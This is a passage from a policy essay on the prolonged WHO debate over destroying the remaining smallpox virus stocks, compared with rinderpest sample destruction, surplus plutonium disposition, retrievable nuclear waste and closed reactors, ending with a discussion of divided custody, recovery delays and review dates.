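Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that WHO first planned to dispose of both stocks in 1993. That date passed, and in 1994 an expert committee again recommended destruction. The committee wanted WHO to keep 500,000 doses of vaccine and the seed virus for making more. The seed is vaccinia, a related but much milder virus, so the world could destroy its variola without giving up the vaccine. The United Nations' *Destruction of Smallpox Virus by 1999 Recommended by Executive Board* (1996) reported that WHO's Executive Board, a smaller group of states that prepares the Assembly's business, followed this advice in January 1996 and proposed destroying the stocks on 30 June 1999.

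The Assembly agreed that May, but it only recommended destruction and made it conditional on a further decision of its own. WHO explained that states meant to use the three years before that decision to reach a broader consensus. Cooper (1996), in *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'*, nevertheless treated the matter as closed, and put the number of remaining samples at 400. In early 1998 WHO asked all 191 members where they stood. Of the 79 that answered, 74 supported destruction, four were undecided and one was opposed. Supporters made up 94 per cent of the replies but only 39 per cent of the membership, so the survey showed little declared opposition to destruction, but not that most states actively wanted it.

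In April 1999 President Clinton decided that the United States, one of the two custodians, would keep its stock in case scientists needed it to develop vaccines against a terrorist attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Refuses to Destroy Its Rare Smallpox Stocks*. A month later the Assembly allowed both laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) adds that the Assembly asked for a new group of experts to establish what research, if any, was needed before states could agree on a date for destroying the virus. This group became the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research.

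In January 2002, after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the Executive Board recommended dropping the 2002 deadline. Japan, which had earlier led the push for destruction, now supported the United States. Only China dissented, but CBS News reported that it could not block the consensus because it was not on the board at the time. The full Assembly accepted the recommendation in May. Frontline's *A virus lives on* (2002) described this as a reversal of the 1996 decision, attributed it to fears of bioterrorism, and said the United States had done the most to build up those fears.

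Under the World Health Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002), retention was still "temporary" and research was to be limited in time. But states would set a new destruction date only when the research results allowed a consensus on one. From then on, the stocks could be kept until there was general agreement to destroy them.

Most of the Assembly's later decisions were deferrals, although news reports often said it had "voted" to keep the virus. In 2005 it kept the stocks again and considered letting scientists alter fragments of the virus to test drugs. More than half of the nearly 20 delegates who spoke in one debate on such research proposals raised concerns about them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO smallpox vaccine reserve gains support*.

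In 2006 Namibia, speaking for 46 African countries, proposed destroying the stocks by June 2010, which would leave time to finish the current research. Third World Network reported that Jordan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean states, said there were already enough genetic sequences and diagnostic tests. The United States offered only a "major review" in 2010, and Russia also opposed the African plan. CIDRAP News (2006) took most of its account of these talks from the Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons and was not a neutral source. But the working group's chairman, Suwit Wibulpolprasert of Thailand, also described difficult talks to Reuters, saying that delegates had met inside the room, outside it, by the lift and even in the restroom. The delegates failed to agree and sent the draft to the Executive Board.

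In the 2007 compromise, the United States got its review, and the decision on destruction moved to 2011. *WHA Agrees on "Major Review" of Smallpox Virus Research* (Lim, 2007) reports that critics of the research got a ban on genetic engineering of the virus. The Assembly also ordered inspections of both laboratories every two years.

In 2011 Russia and the United States asked to keep the virus and to wait five years before discussing a date for destroying it. Many other states wanted it destroyed as soon as possible. After two days without a deal, the Assembly put the question off until 2014 (Medical Xpress, *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples*, 2011). Both sides presented this as a success. Lim wrote in *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* (2011) that states had thwarted the American attempt to prolong retention. Nils Daulaire, the head of the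 American delegation, called the delay a good outcome because the research would go on (Hensley, *WHO Grants Smallpox A Reprieve*). Daulaire's reading has held up better, since the virus had still not been destroyed when the three years ended.

The Assembly reaffirmed in 2011 that the stocks should be destroyed once the research allowed. When it discussed a timetable for destruction again in 2014, the main new development was an inquiry into whether laboratories could now make the virus artificially. In 2016 the Assembly asked the Advisory Committee to look again at what research still needed live virus, and agreed to discuss destruction again in 2019. For that meeting, WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) set out the committee's divided views and invited states to note the report.

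The latest review was in 2024. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee now advises by consensus keeping the stocks, the Assembly "endorsed" this advice, and the next review is due by 2029. *Progress reports* (2025), also from WHO, gives a more modest account. Member states noted that the research had helped in the response to mpox, a related disease, and that it should continue. This account, still headed "destruction of variola virus stocks", mentions no vote or new resolution.

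### Escape, inspection and unequal custody

Supporters of destruction have always argued mainly that the virus could escape. At the 2002 board meeting the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that only early destruction could really guarantee the eradication of smallpox. Destroying the two remaining stocks would eliminate the risk of the virus escaping from them, but the strength of this argument depends on how large that risk is.

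WHO sent teams of experts to both laboratories in October 1999 and February 2000, according to *Smallpox eradication* (2000), its report to that year's Assembly. Regular inspections date from the 2007 resolution. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists fifteen from March 2009 to May 2026, eight in Atlanta and seven at Koltsovo. By 2019, successive teams had found that both laboratories met international standards and that the stocks were secure, though they also recommended improvements.

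These findings are reassuring, but the inspections have not kept to their schedule as strictly as the Assembly asked. Inspectors visited VECTOR in early February 2019 and did not return until October 2023, four years and eight months later. The coronavirus pandemic fell within that gap. So did a gas explosion at VECTOR in September 2019, which injured one worker but happened away from the virus store and did not damage the samples.

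According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, inspectors usually visit after a laboratory has shut down and cleaned its rooms for yearly maintenance. This lets them enter areas that are hard to reach when people are handling live virus. It also means they see little of the laboratory's everyday work and have to judge it from documents and conversations with staff.

Even a perfect record would not show that the stocks are safe to keep, for the same reason that the consortium could not measure its own risk by watching one freezer. If the two laboratories together had a 2 per cent chance of an escape each year, the chance of no escape between 1984 and 2026 would still be better than two in five. Inspectors can confirm that the doors, filters and procedures are sound, but they cannot show that the risk is as low as one in several hundred a year. The difference between that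 risk and 2 per cent matters a good deal because the virus spreads between people, most of whom are no longer vaccinated.

WHO also has limited power over what it inspects. After its 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO stated that CDC remained responsible for safe storage. The arrangement came under more strain in January 2026, when the American government announced that it had left WHO (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Whether the exit is complete is open to dispute. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* points out that WHO's rules require a departing member to settle its debts first, and the United States had not paid.

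In March a group of senators wrote to the health secretary and the secretary of state about the consequences for the smallpox stocks. They asked whether the United States would still accept WHO's inspections, and how it would now check on Russia, since CDC staff had taken part in past inspections of the Russian laboratory. They warned that American non-compliance could give Russia an excuse to stop complying too (Senator Kaine's office, 2026).

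WHO did inspect CDC in Atlanta, from 27 April to 1 May 2026, less than seven weeks after the letter. WHO (2026) reported that CDC still met international standards and that nothing needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to deal with some remaining points. WHO had inspected VECTOR the previous November. The inspections have therefore continued despite the US withdrawal from WHO, which might well have ended them. But the Atlanta inspection went ahead because the US government chose to admit the inspectors, and a later government might refuse.

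Unequal custody is a separate complaint, which would remain even if the risk of an escape were tiny. Two countries hold the virus, but an outbreak might do most harm in countries that have neither the virus nor much vaccine. In 2006 the African states asked for a date for destroying the stocks and for an advisory committee that represented the world more broadly. WHO's figures for 2019 support their concern. WHO held 2.8 million doses of vaccine, and member states had pledged another 27 million. Together these were at most about one in twenty of the estimated 600 to 700 million doses stockpiled around the world. WHO's advisers judged that its share might be enough, because they planned to vaccinate only patients' contacts and first responders, and because manufacturers could make more.

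In a report to the Executive Board ahead of the 2024 Assembly, WHO relayed the Advisory Committee's finding that countries had not had fair access to vaccines and medicines during the global mpox outbreak. This strengthens the complaint about custody, but destroying the virus would not have provided any more doses. Governments that keep the stocks for the world's benefit could also share the products of their research, and the committee's finding suggests that so far they have done this badly.

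### What the research produced

Supporters of retention said that scientists needed live variola to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. They can point to tecovirimat, which the American drug regulator approved in July 2018 as the first medicine for treating smallpox, and to NIOCH-14, which Russia approved in 2022. Some regulators have since approved these drugs for mpox, and newer vaccines cause fewer side effects.

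The approvals were slow, though. The first came nineteen years after the Assembly postponed destruction and seven years after Daulaire said a three-year delay would bring the medicines closer. The approvals also do not prove that the developers needed the live virus at every stage. A fair test would have to compare what happened with what the same money could have achieved using related viruses and variola's genetic sequence, which nobody can do now.

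The Advisory Committee's opinions in 2018 are more informative, because its members had to consider each kind of research separately. Most thought that developing safer vaccines did not require live virus, beyond studies already approved. They were divided on diagnostic tests. Most thought that work on antiviral drugs still required live virus, and they particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, the only one available, in case the virus became resistant to it.

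This last argument has since gained some support. By 2025 researchers had seen resistance to tecovirimat in rare cases among mpox patients who needed long treatment. The Advisory Committee recommended further work on antivirals at both laboratories, but wanted research on tests to use as little live virus as possible. The case for keeping the virus for drug research therefore looks reasonably good, although by 2018 the debate over vaccine research had largely been settled in favor of destruction.

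WHO now emphasises that vaccines and drugs developed against smallpox can also be used against mpox, a benefit that hardly featured in the debates of the 1990s. Health services used them between 2022 and 2024, when 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed cases of mpox and 272 deaths. The possibility of unknown uses was a weak reason to keep the consortium's microbe, but in the case of smallpox an unexpected use did turn up.

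People can easily give the stored virus too much credit for the mpox response. Smallpox vaccines are made from vaccinia, which the 1994 committee intended to keep anyway, so destroying variola would not have left the world without a vaccine against mpox. Live variola may have helped researchers test products, and it probably contributed more to the antivirals than to the vaccines. People who cite mpox as a reason to keep the stocks need to show how much of the response depended on the stored variola rather than on smallpox research in general.

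### Samples nobody had declared

The American government also kept its stock because others might have undeclared supplies of the virus. In 1999 Ken Bernard, an adviser to Clinton, said that officials were fairly sure most of the remaining virus was in the two declared stocks but could not be certain. If a hostile state or a terrorist group had its own supply, destroying the declared stocks would remove the virus only from countries that followed the rules.

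In June 2014 workers at an American government facility in Bethesda, Maryland, found 16 vials, probably from the 1950s, that were labelled variola or looked as if they might contain it. Tests found live virus in six of them. The samples included three known strains and one previously unknown strain. CDC sequenced the virus and then, in February 2015, destroyed all the samples in front of WHO witnesses.

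The discovery confirmed that the official inventory was incomplete, but it didn't support the fear of a secret enemy arsenal. The vials had been forgotten in the country that had warned most loudly about undeclared stocks, and for decades nobody had guarded them as smallpox. If anything, they showed how easily a custodian can lose track of a small object that keeps for a long time.

They also leave open what should happen to the official stocks. Keeping variola in Atlanta protects people against a vial held elsewhere only if the research leads to better drugs and tests, since it does not help anyone find the vial. *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, reports a more specific benefit raised in 2015 by a group of experts advising WHO on synthetic biology. The group thought that doctors facing an outbreak in a remote place would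 benefit from a reference sample to compare the virus with.

PHM pointed out that if the aim is quick comparison, more places should hold the virus, which would raise the risk of an escape in order to speed up the response to one. It considered faster diagnosis the only remaining argument for keeping the virus and wanted that argument examined more rigorously. Calling this the only argument seems too strong, given the case for a second drug, but the objection to spreading the virus to more laboratories is a good one.

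CDC kept the information from the vials and destroyed the vials themselves, including the only known samples of the new strain. The Assembly could do the same with the official stocks. CDC's willingness to destroy a strain it had just discovered suggests that the American government values its large collection more for the experiments it allows than for preserving every strain.

### How DNA synthesis changed both sides

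When the Assembly first planned destruction, states could assume that the two freezers held the last of the virus, apart from any undeclared samples. By 2016 they could no longer assume this, because advances in making DNA meant that a laboratory might in principle recreate variola without possessing any. The 2015 expert group concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. The risk became more concrete when researchers reported making horsepox, a related virus, from DNA. WHO's Advisory Committee heard about this work in 2016, and a journal published it in January 2018.

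This weakens the case for destruction, because a state that incinerates its stock can no longer be confident that variola has gone for good. The American health secretary Kathleen Sebelius made this argument in 2011. She called immediate destruction merely symbolic, because the genome was available online and the technology to use it existed. In the same article she called destruction irrevocable and said it should wait until the world had permanently eliminated the threat of smallpox.

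The two descriptions do not fit together well. If people can recreate the virus, destroying the samples is less final than it was, because a future government that badly needed variola for research could have it remade. If the threat now includes synthesis, nobody can permanently eliminate it, so her condition for destruction would never be met.

DNA synthesis also weakens the case for retention. In the consortium's calculation, storage added very little when rebuilding was cheap and researchers could learn what they needed without the stored material. Variola seems to have moved somewhat closer to those conditions. The stored samples are no longer the only possible source of the virus, so destroying them would lose less than it once would have, while an escape would be as deadly as before.

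The possibility of synthesis strengthens the case for being prepared. If smallpox could return from a laboratory that nobody is watching, drugs, vaccines and tests become more valuable, and so does any research that needs live virus. A government can accept this and still conclude that the existing drugs and vaccines are good enough, or that related viruses can be used for the remaining research. The risk of synthesis settles the argument in favour of retention only for experiments that cannot be done any other way, though supporters of retention tend to treat it as settling the whole argument.

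Rules can also make destruction harder to reverse than the technology alone would. Under WHO's recommendations, nobody may try to produce live variola from DNA, and no laboratory except the two custodians may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome. If states destroyed the stocks and later wanted the virus back, they would have to agree to lift the ban on producing it. Judging by their record on smallpox, this could take years. The ban is still sensible because it is meant to stop everybody else from making the virus, but anyone who calls destruction reversible should take into account the time and agreement needed to lift it.

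The ban is also limited because WHO can only recommend such rules and relies on member states to write them into national law. Destroying the official stocks would make violations slightly easier to detect, because no laboratory would have permission to hold variola and any sample that inspectors found would be clearly illegal. The gain would be small because only two laboratories are permitted to hold the virus today, and their locations are well known.

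### Would destruction in 1999 have been final?

According to the campaign group PHM, the 2015 expert group observed that the danger of synthesis would not have arisen if states had destroyed the last stocks in 1996, "as originally mandated", because nobody had sequenced the virus by then. PHM's *Smallpox eradication*, a later briefing for the 2024 Assembly, repeats the point and also questions whether vaccine supplies would be sufficient and fairly shared.

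PHM reports this claim at second hand, and it is doubtful. If it were right, the first postponement would have been a disaster, since it would have given scientists time to record the virus's sequence, which, unlike the samples, could not be destroyed. But the claim is wrong about the plan. The Assembly's 1996 resolution set 30 June 1999 as the date for destruction and required another decision first, so what matters is how much scientists had recorded by the summer of 1999. If they had a complete sequence by then, incinerating the samples would not have destroyed it or prevented its later use.

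Whether destruction was final would also depend on what states did with their records. A government that planned to destroy a virus would have had good reason to sequence it first, for the sake of future tests and vaccines, as CDC did with the vials from Maryland. To make destruction final, states would also have had to give up that knowledge or keep it secret for good. The proposals of the 1990s would have destroyed the samples but not any data gathered from them, and the people who had worked with the virus would have kept their knowledge.

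Destroying the two official stocks in 1999 would not have eliminated the virus, even if nobody had sequenced it. Vials from the 1950s that held live variola were still in a storage room in Maryland, where they were found fifteen years later. South Africa also kept cloned fragments of the virus's DNA until January 2014, when it destroyed them under WHO supervision. The Assembly therefore could not have known in 1999 whether destroying the official stocks would eliminate the last of the virus or its DNA.

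The plan still had benefits. It would have ended the risk of an escape from Atlanta and Koltsovo, which has now lasted another 27 years, and stopped research that adds to what people know about the virus. The losses are harder to estimate. The drugs might have arrived later or not at all. Nobody needed them to treat smallpox in those years, though some mpox patients received them. A supporter of destruction in 1999 could reasonably have thought the benefits outweighed the losses, but should have described the plan as a reduction in risk, because it could not guarantee that the virus would be gone permanently.

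### Deciding by deferral

The Assembly never took a final decision to keep variola. It took a series of limited ones, each of which left destruction for later:

| Year | Delay granted | What was supposed to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | up to 3 years | experts identify the research that is needed |
| 2002 | no date | research results allow a consensus |
| 2007 | 4 years | a major review of the research |
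| 2011 | 3 years | states look at the subject again |
| 2016 | 3 years | experts review the need for live virus |
| 2024 | 5 years or less | research continues, partly because of mpox |

None of the delays with a set end date was longer than five years. Each was easy to reverse, because the next Assembly could have set a date for destruction and the laboratories could have destroyed the virus quickly. By the review planned for 2029, however, the virus will have been kept for 30 years past the 1999 deadline for destroying it.

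The smallpox stocks have probably survived so many reviews because the chance of destruction at each one was close to zero. Schubert and Garfinkel's argument about repeated opportunities might otherwise suggest that the stocks were bound to be destroyed eventually. Winning a single vote in Geneva was not enough, because destruction required a consensus that included the custodians, who did not want it. Even if the 74 states that supported destruction in the 1998 survey had outvoted everyone else, they could not have destroyed the stocks in Atlanta themselves. Under a formal supermajority rule, they would at least have known how many more supporters they needed.

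The delays did produce knowledge, which is what justifies waiting in the economists' models. The Assembly asked for research, paid attention to reviews and learned that vaccine work no longer needed live virus. But it is hard to tell which findings, if any, would have led the custodians to destroy their stocks. When the first drug arrived, the Advisory Committee asked for a second. Four decades after smallpox disappeared, mpox became another reason to continue the research. Each of these reasons may be sound, but because states never specified in advance what would count as enough, there could always be another worthwhile project. The committee that supervised the research also advised on whether to continue it.

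PHM reports that the 2015 experts thought a refusal to destroy variola would make governments unlikely to destroy any dangerous pathogen after eradicating it. That is a strong prediction to base on one virus with two unusually powerful custodians. The later handling of rinderpest, an eradicated cattle disease, is a fairer test.

The Assembly's delay also means that destroying the stocks would achieve less than it once might have. In 1999, if no sequence was available, destruction might have made variola very hard to obtain for anyone without a forgotten vial. Today it would remove two guarded collections, but other laboratories might be able to make the virus. The states can still destroy the stocks at little cost whenever they agree to.

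## Arrangements between destruction and readiness for use

In the smallpox debate, states argued mainly about whether to keep two stocks of virus or none, but CDC took a middle course with the vials from Maryland and kept only the virus's genetic sequence. Many technologies allow similar arrangements. A group can choose how much work, money and time it will take to recover the technology, and it can often make recovery harder for a thief than for itself.

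The consortium could keep its microbe growing in a tank, ready for release. It could also freeze the microbe, put the freezer in a vault that takes six months to open, or burn the cultures and keep only the notes. Governments, laboratories and companies have tried similar arrangements with a cattle virus, surplus plutonium, radioactive waste and closed power stations.

### Recording a virus and then destroying it

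In 2011, rinderpest, a lethal cattle disease, became the second disease to be eradicated, after smallpox. Thousands of virus samples remained in 40 laboratories across 36 countries, according to the BBC's *Largest world stock of animal-killing virus destroyed by UK lab*. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health chose a few high-security laboratories to hold the virus and encouraged the others to send their samples there. The Pirbright Institute's *Rinderpest destruction what happens next* lists six of these laboratories, in Britain, France, Ethiopia, Japan, China and the United States.

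Many researchers were reluctant to destroy their samples, partly in case somebody needed them for a vaccine and partly because the collections were a historical record. Lab News' *A very positive destruction* reports that the World Organisation for Animal Health responded by offering to support the sequencing of the samples on condition that the laboratories then destroyed them. The organisation also monitors the remaining samples through a yearly survey.

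The Pirbright Institute in Surrey sequenced nearly 200 samples of rinderpest virus and destroyed more than 3,000 vials. It destroyed the last of its archive on 14 June 2019, according to the institute's *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019). *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* describes the sequencing, which covered 51 wild viruses and three types of vaccine strain. The stated purpose was to let the institute destroy its stocks and still be able to recover the viruses if anyone ever needed them.

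The institute therefore kept the option of recreating the virus but could no longer experiment on the original samples. Anyone who wanted the virus back would have to build it first. The project allowed for a minimal number of reference samples, according to the Pirbright Institute, and five other laboratories had permission to hold the virus, so the destruction was less complete than the headlines suggested.

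Recording a virus's genetic sequence and destroying the samples also changes who can recover the virus. A frozen sample is available only to its custodian and anyone who gets past the guards, while anyone with a copy of the sequence and the necessary skill can build the virus. The method removes the risk that a sample will leak or be stolen, but it leaves a risk of misuse that grows as laboratories get better at making viruses. It works best where the custodian can keep the sequence private or where few people could use it.

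Storing samples adds little when they are easy to rebuild and research can continue without them. A good record can help with both, so it is sensible to sequence samples before destroying them unless the record itself is the main danger.

Pirbright's destruction of 3,000 vials of rinderpest virus is evidence against the prediction that refusing to destroy variola would discourage governments from destroying any other dangerous pathogen. Pirbright may have destroyed the vials partly because sequencing the virus came with an obligation to destroy it, whereas the World Health Assembly let research on variola continue without saying which results would end it.

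### Plutonium that is hard to use again

Plutonium from dismantled warheads is harder to dispose of than highly enriched uranium. Engineers can make the uranium useless for weapons by mixing it with ordinary uranium, but they have no practical equivalent for plutonium. A reactor uses up some of it, but the spent fuel still contains plutonium that could go into a bomb. Governments can therefore decide only how hard it will be to recover.

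In 1994 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed the "spent fuel standard", under which surplus weapons plutonium should become roughly as hard to obtain, process and use in weapons as the plutonium in spent fuel from civilian reactors. This was a maximum as well as a minimum, for reasons a later committee explained in the National Academies' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium*. The world would soon have more than 1,000 tonnes of plutonium in civilian spent fuel. If governments made their surplus much harder to recover than that, they would spend extra money and time, but a thief could still turn to the larger stock.

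The committee considered two ways of meeting it. One was to mix the plutonium into reactor fuel, known as mixed oxide or MOX fuel, and use it once in a power station. The other was to seal the plutonium in glass with highly radioactive waste. The proposed glass log held about as much plutonium as the type of fuel assembly the committee used for comparison, but it weighed 2,200 kilograms instead of 660, which would make it harder to carry off. The log would give off about a third as much radiation as the assembly, but that was still very high.

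Guards, fences and vaults did not count towards the standard. If they had, a government could have met it by putting pure plutonium in a strong enough vault. Guards also do little to stop their own government from putting the material back into weapons, and the National Academies saw a danger in the mere possibility that the United States or Russia might do so. Other countries might conclude that both wanted to keep that option, and arms control would suffer even if neither ever rebuilt a warhead. Material that was physically hard to reuse would be better evidence of their intentions.

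Even so, the state that owns the material could recover it from spent fuel or glass if it was willing to do the work. The barrier also weakens as the radiation that protects spent fuel fades. The committee therefore used fuel 20 to 30 years old for comparison and wanted governments to strengthen guards and other outside protection over time.

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to treat 34 tonnes of plutonium, enough for thousands of weapons. The United States planned to turn 25.5 tonnes into MOX fuel and seal up the rest, but dropped the plan for sealing in 2002. Its fuel plant, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, was due to process all 34 tonnes by January 2019. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American warheads, cancelled the unfinished plant in October 2018. The agency estimated that building and running it would cost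 $50 billion, on top of some $5 billion already spent, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 30 No. 16*.

The replacement plan was to mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository more than 600 metres down in a salt bed in New Mexico. An independent review put the cost at $18.2 billion over 31 years. In 2020 a committee of the National Academies found the plan technically workable if the government solved several problems, but concluded that diluted plutonium did not meet the spent fuel standard because it lacked the radiation that makes spent fuel dangerous to handle. The United States could dig it up and reprocess it. After the repository closed, another state or a group with enough mining expertise could do the same, perhaps undetected, because there were no plans for underground sensors.

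The agreement with Russia also broke down. Russia suspended it in October 2016, citing unfriendly American actions, and formally withdrew in October 2025 (IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025)). When the United States still planned to bury its surplus plutonium, *Sociotechnical risks posed by the geologic disposal of weapons plutonium* concluded that decades of effort and billions of dollars had not reduced either country's stockpile.

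In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. On 27 May 2026 the department began negotiating with five companies that might use nearly 20 tonnes of the plutonium in advanced reactors or reactor research (Department of Energy, 2026). Members of Congress had already objected that transferring the material to private industry would make it easier for terrorists or hostile states to obtain (Nilsen, 2026, *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*). Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works against the spread of nuclear weapons, told The Spokesman-Review (*U.S. seeks to give weapons-grade plutonium to startups for fuel*) that other countries had tried plutonium as fuel and decided they needed to dispose of it permanently.

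Using the plutonium once and leaving it in the spent fuel would probably come closer to the 1994 standard than dilution would. But the standard was based on the assumption that nobody would reprocess the spent fuel afterwards, and the department also expects the companies to build recycling and processing plants. The material would have to travel to these plants in a form still usable in weapons. The National Academies had warned against judging a method only by its final product, since every extra handling step gives thieves another opportunity.

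NNSA has meanwhile decided to convert the Savannah River plant to the opposite purpose, making plutonium cores, the part of a warhead that starts the explosion. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reports the latest cost baseline. Most of the surplus has spent three decades in storage in a form ready for weapons, although one of the 1994 study's criteria, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *U.S.-German Cooperation in the Elimination of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1995), was to minimise that time.

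### Waste that later generations can reach

The plutonium programme tried to make recovery difficult, whereas people who plan to bury radioactive waste have been making recovery easier. Engineers use "storage" when they intend to retrieve the waste and "disposal" when they do not. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, has proposed an option between the two, which Bergen examines in a chapter on geological disposal.

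The agency distinguishes retrievability, the ability to take the waste back out, from the ability to change earlier decisions while a repository is being planned and filled. Changing decisions and retrieving waste both become more expensive with each step. Crews can remove a package fairly easily while the tunnel is open, but this becomes harder once they seal the package in place and much harder once they fill the tunnels. The agency's scheme covers the period before final closure, which may last up to 100 years after the first waste goes in. French law requires a deep repository to remain reversible for at least a century.

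Supporters of final burial argue that the generation that used the electricity should deal with the waste. Spent fuel stays hazardous for about 200,000 years. Reprocessing can cut that to about 5,000, but it separates plutonium, which creates the risks just described. No institution has lasted close to even 5,000 years. If guards had only a one in ten chance of disappearing each century, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 5,000. A repository that stays safe unattended would spare later generations the work of guarding the waste and the danger of neglecting it.

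Those who want the waste to stay retrievable answer that later generations might want the uranium and plutonium as fuel, find a way to make the waste harmless, or discover that the repository leaks. The Nuclear Energy Agency accepts all these reasons and adds that retrievability may help win public support.

The French sociologist Yannick Barthe objected that the agency's timetable does not fit its reasons. A method of neutralising the waste may take much longer than a century to develop, and a repository's performance is harder to predict for the distant future than for its first decades. Retrieval would therefore be most useful when it is hardest. The objection is strong for future uses and treatments but weaker for construction faults, some of which should appear while the tunnels are still open.

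Bergen extends the criticism by ranking ways to undo a technology's bad effects according to how closely they restore the earlier situation. The best is to remove the source of the problem and let the surroundings recover. The second is to remove the source and rebuild what it damaged, the third is to contain it, and the last is to compensate the victims. Burial is a form of containment. Bergen accepts that nobody may yet be able to make such waste harmless, so his ranking is a reason to continue research and keep the waste accessible, but it doesn't identify a better place to put it today.

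Both sides overstate what closing a repository does. After closure, later generations can still choose to retrieve the waste by mining, and the rules for the New Mexico repository require that retrieval remain possible. Those generations also still need to know where the waste is and avoid drilling into it. The two sides' real disagreement is over how to divide the burden between people who may want the waste back and people who may want nothing to do with it. A long open period makes sense if the present generation sets aside money for the guards and the eventual closure. Without that money, later generations have to pay for both.

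Much of America's nuclear waste has stayed at the surface while the argument continues, although hardly anybody on either side proposed that as the permanent answer. Environmental groups opposed temporary stores because they feared these would become permanent, while Congress limited its support for such stores because they might delay final burial. In 1987 Congress confined the search for a burial site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and in 2011 the Obama administration gave up further work there. Yucca Mountain remains the only site designated for the country's spent fuel but has never received any, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026). Oklahoma, Utah and Tennessee are now negotiating over new nuclear sites. The Oklahoma plan would place welded canisters in horizontal boreholes, but Congress would have to pass a law first.

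### Reactors that can start again

Closed power stations are a more ordinary case. A country that dismantles one loses money and flexibility, but it can build another. The owner of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania shut it down in 2019, and the Palisades reactor in Michigan closed in 2022. Most of the equipment at both was still there when companies decided to prepare them for a restart. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023 and chose to dismantle its closed plants.

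An owner that leaves a closed reactor standing keeps the parts that are expensive and slow to build, such as the reactor vessel, the turbine hall and the grid connection. It first loses the trained operators, who find other jobs, and the legal permission to run the plant. To keep a restart practical, the owner would need to keep paying some of the staff and inspecting unused parts. If it does neither, restarting may after some years cost nearly as much as building a new reactor. Dismantling the reactor at that point gives up much less than dismantling it on the day it closed.

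### Custodians, delays and alarms

These arrangements also change with age, so one that suits a group today may not suit it in thirty years:

| Arrangement | Who could recover the technology | What happens to recovery over time |
|---|---|---|
| Virus sequenced and samples destroyed | anyone with the sequence and the skill to use it | easier as laboratories improve |
| Plutonium in spent fuel or glass | mainly the state that owns it | easier as the radiation fades |
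| Diluted plutonium in a closed repository | its owner, or others able to mine unnoticed | easier as mining skills spread |
| Reactor shut but left standing | its owner | harder as staff leave and parts decay |

A custodian of dangerous material needs to add protection over time. The owner of an idle reactor has to spend money to keep it from becoming too difficult to bring back into use. In both cases, a group that makes no further decisions will end up with a different arrangement from the one it chose.

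One way to control recovery is to divide custody, a term people use for two different arrangements. In one, each holder keeps its own samples, as the rinderpest laboratories do. A fire at one laboratory would not destroy all the samples, but a leak from any of them would release the virus. If the consortium kept its microbe in six equally safe freezers, the escape risk for each could be only about a sixth of what it would accept from a single freezer. With a perfect test, that would reduce the limit for each freezer from 0.28 per cent a year to about 0.05 per cent.

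Requiring several custodians to cooperate has the opposite effect. Suppose the freezer has three locks, each with its own keyholder. Over ten years, each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of letting a thief copy the key and a 10 per cent chance of losing it for good. All these chances are independent.

| Keys needed to open the freezer | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that the owners still have enough keys |
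|---|---|---|
| The only key to a single lock | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |

The rule of any two is better than a single key in both respects, but it depends on the keyholders failing independently. Three offices paid from one budget will probably run short of money together, and two keyholders who answer to the same minister will open the freezer if that minister tells them to. Rival governments are more independent, but they may stop cooperating for reasons unrelated to the freezer, as the Russian withdrawal shows.

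Another way is to make recovery slow. This is worth doing only if somebody will notice the attempt in time. For the spent fuel standard, the National Academies counted a physical barrier as adequate only in relation to how long a thief would probably have before the authorities discovered the attempt and intervened. The same idea gives a rough rule for any stored technology:

time to notice + time to intervene < time to recover < warning before the group needs it

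If inspectors visit the consortium every three months and the police need another month to act, breaking into the vault should take more than four months. The consortium can still retrieve the microbe in time if it expects a year's warning before needing it. With inspections every two years, as the Assembly ordered for smallpox, a break-in would have to take more than 25 months, and the consortium could not retrieve its own microbe in time. A reliable alarm is therefore often more useful than a thicker wall. The buried plutonium in New Mexico would have had plenty of rock above it but no alarm after the site closed.

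The right delay depends on what the material may be needed for. Epidemics come with little warning, so a vault that takes six months to open could make the stored material useless for responding to one. The owner then has to rely more on guards and divided control, or accept that the material is only for research.

### Reviews and what follows if nobody holds them

A review date obliges a group to reconsider its decision, but the date should fall when the group is likely to have new information. The smallpox reviews took place every few years, whether or not the research had settled anything. With nuclear waste, the last good opportunity to review the decision may pass long before anyone has the relevant knowledge. A group could instead tie a review to an event, such as the completion of a trial or the invention of a cheaper way to rebuild the technology, and set a latest date in case the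 event never happens.

People also miss reviews. Inspectors did not visit VECTOR for more than four years, and nobody reviewed the vials in Maryland because nobody remembered they existed. The group should decide at the start what will happen if a review is missed.

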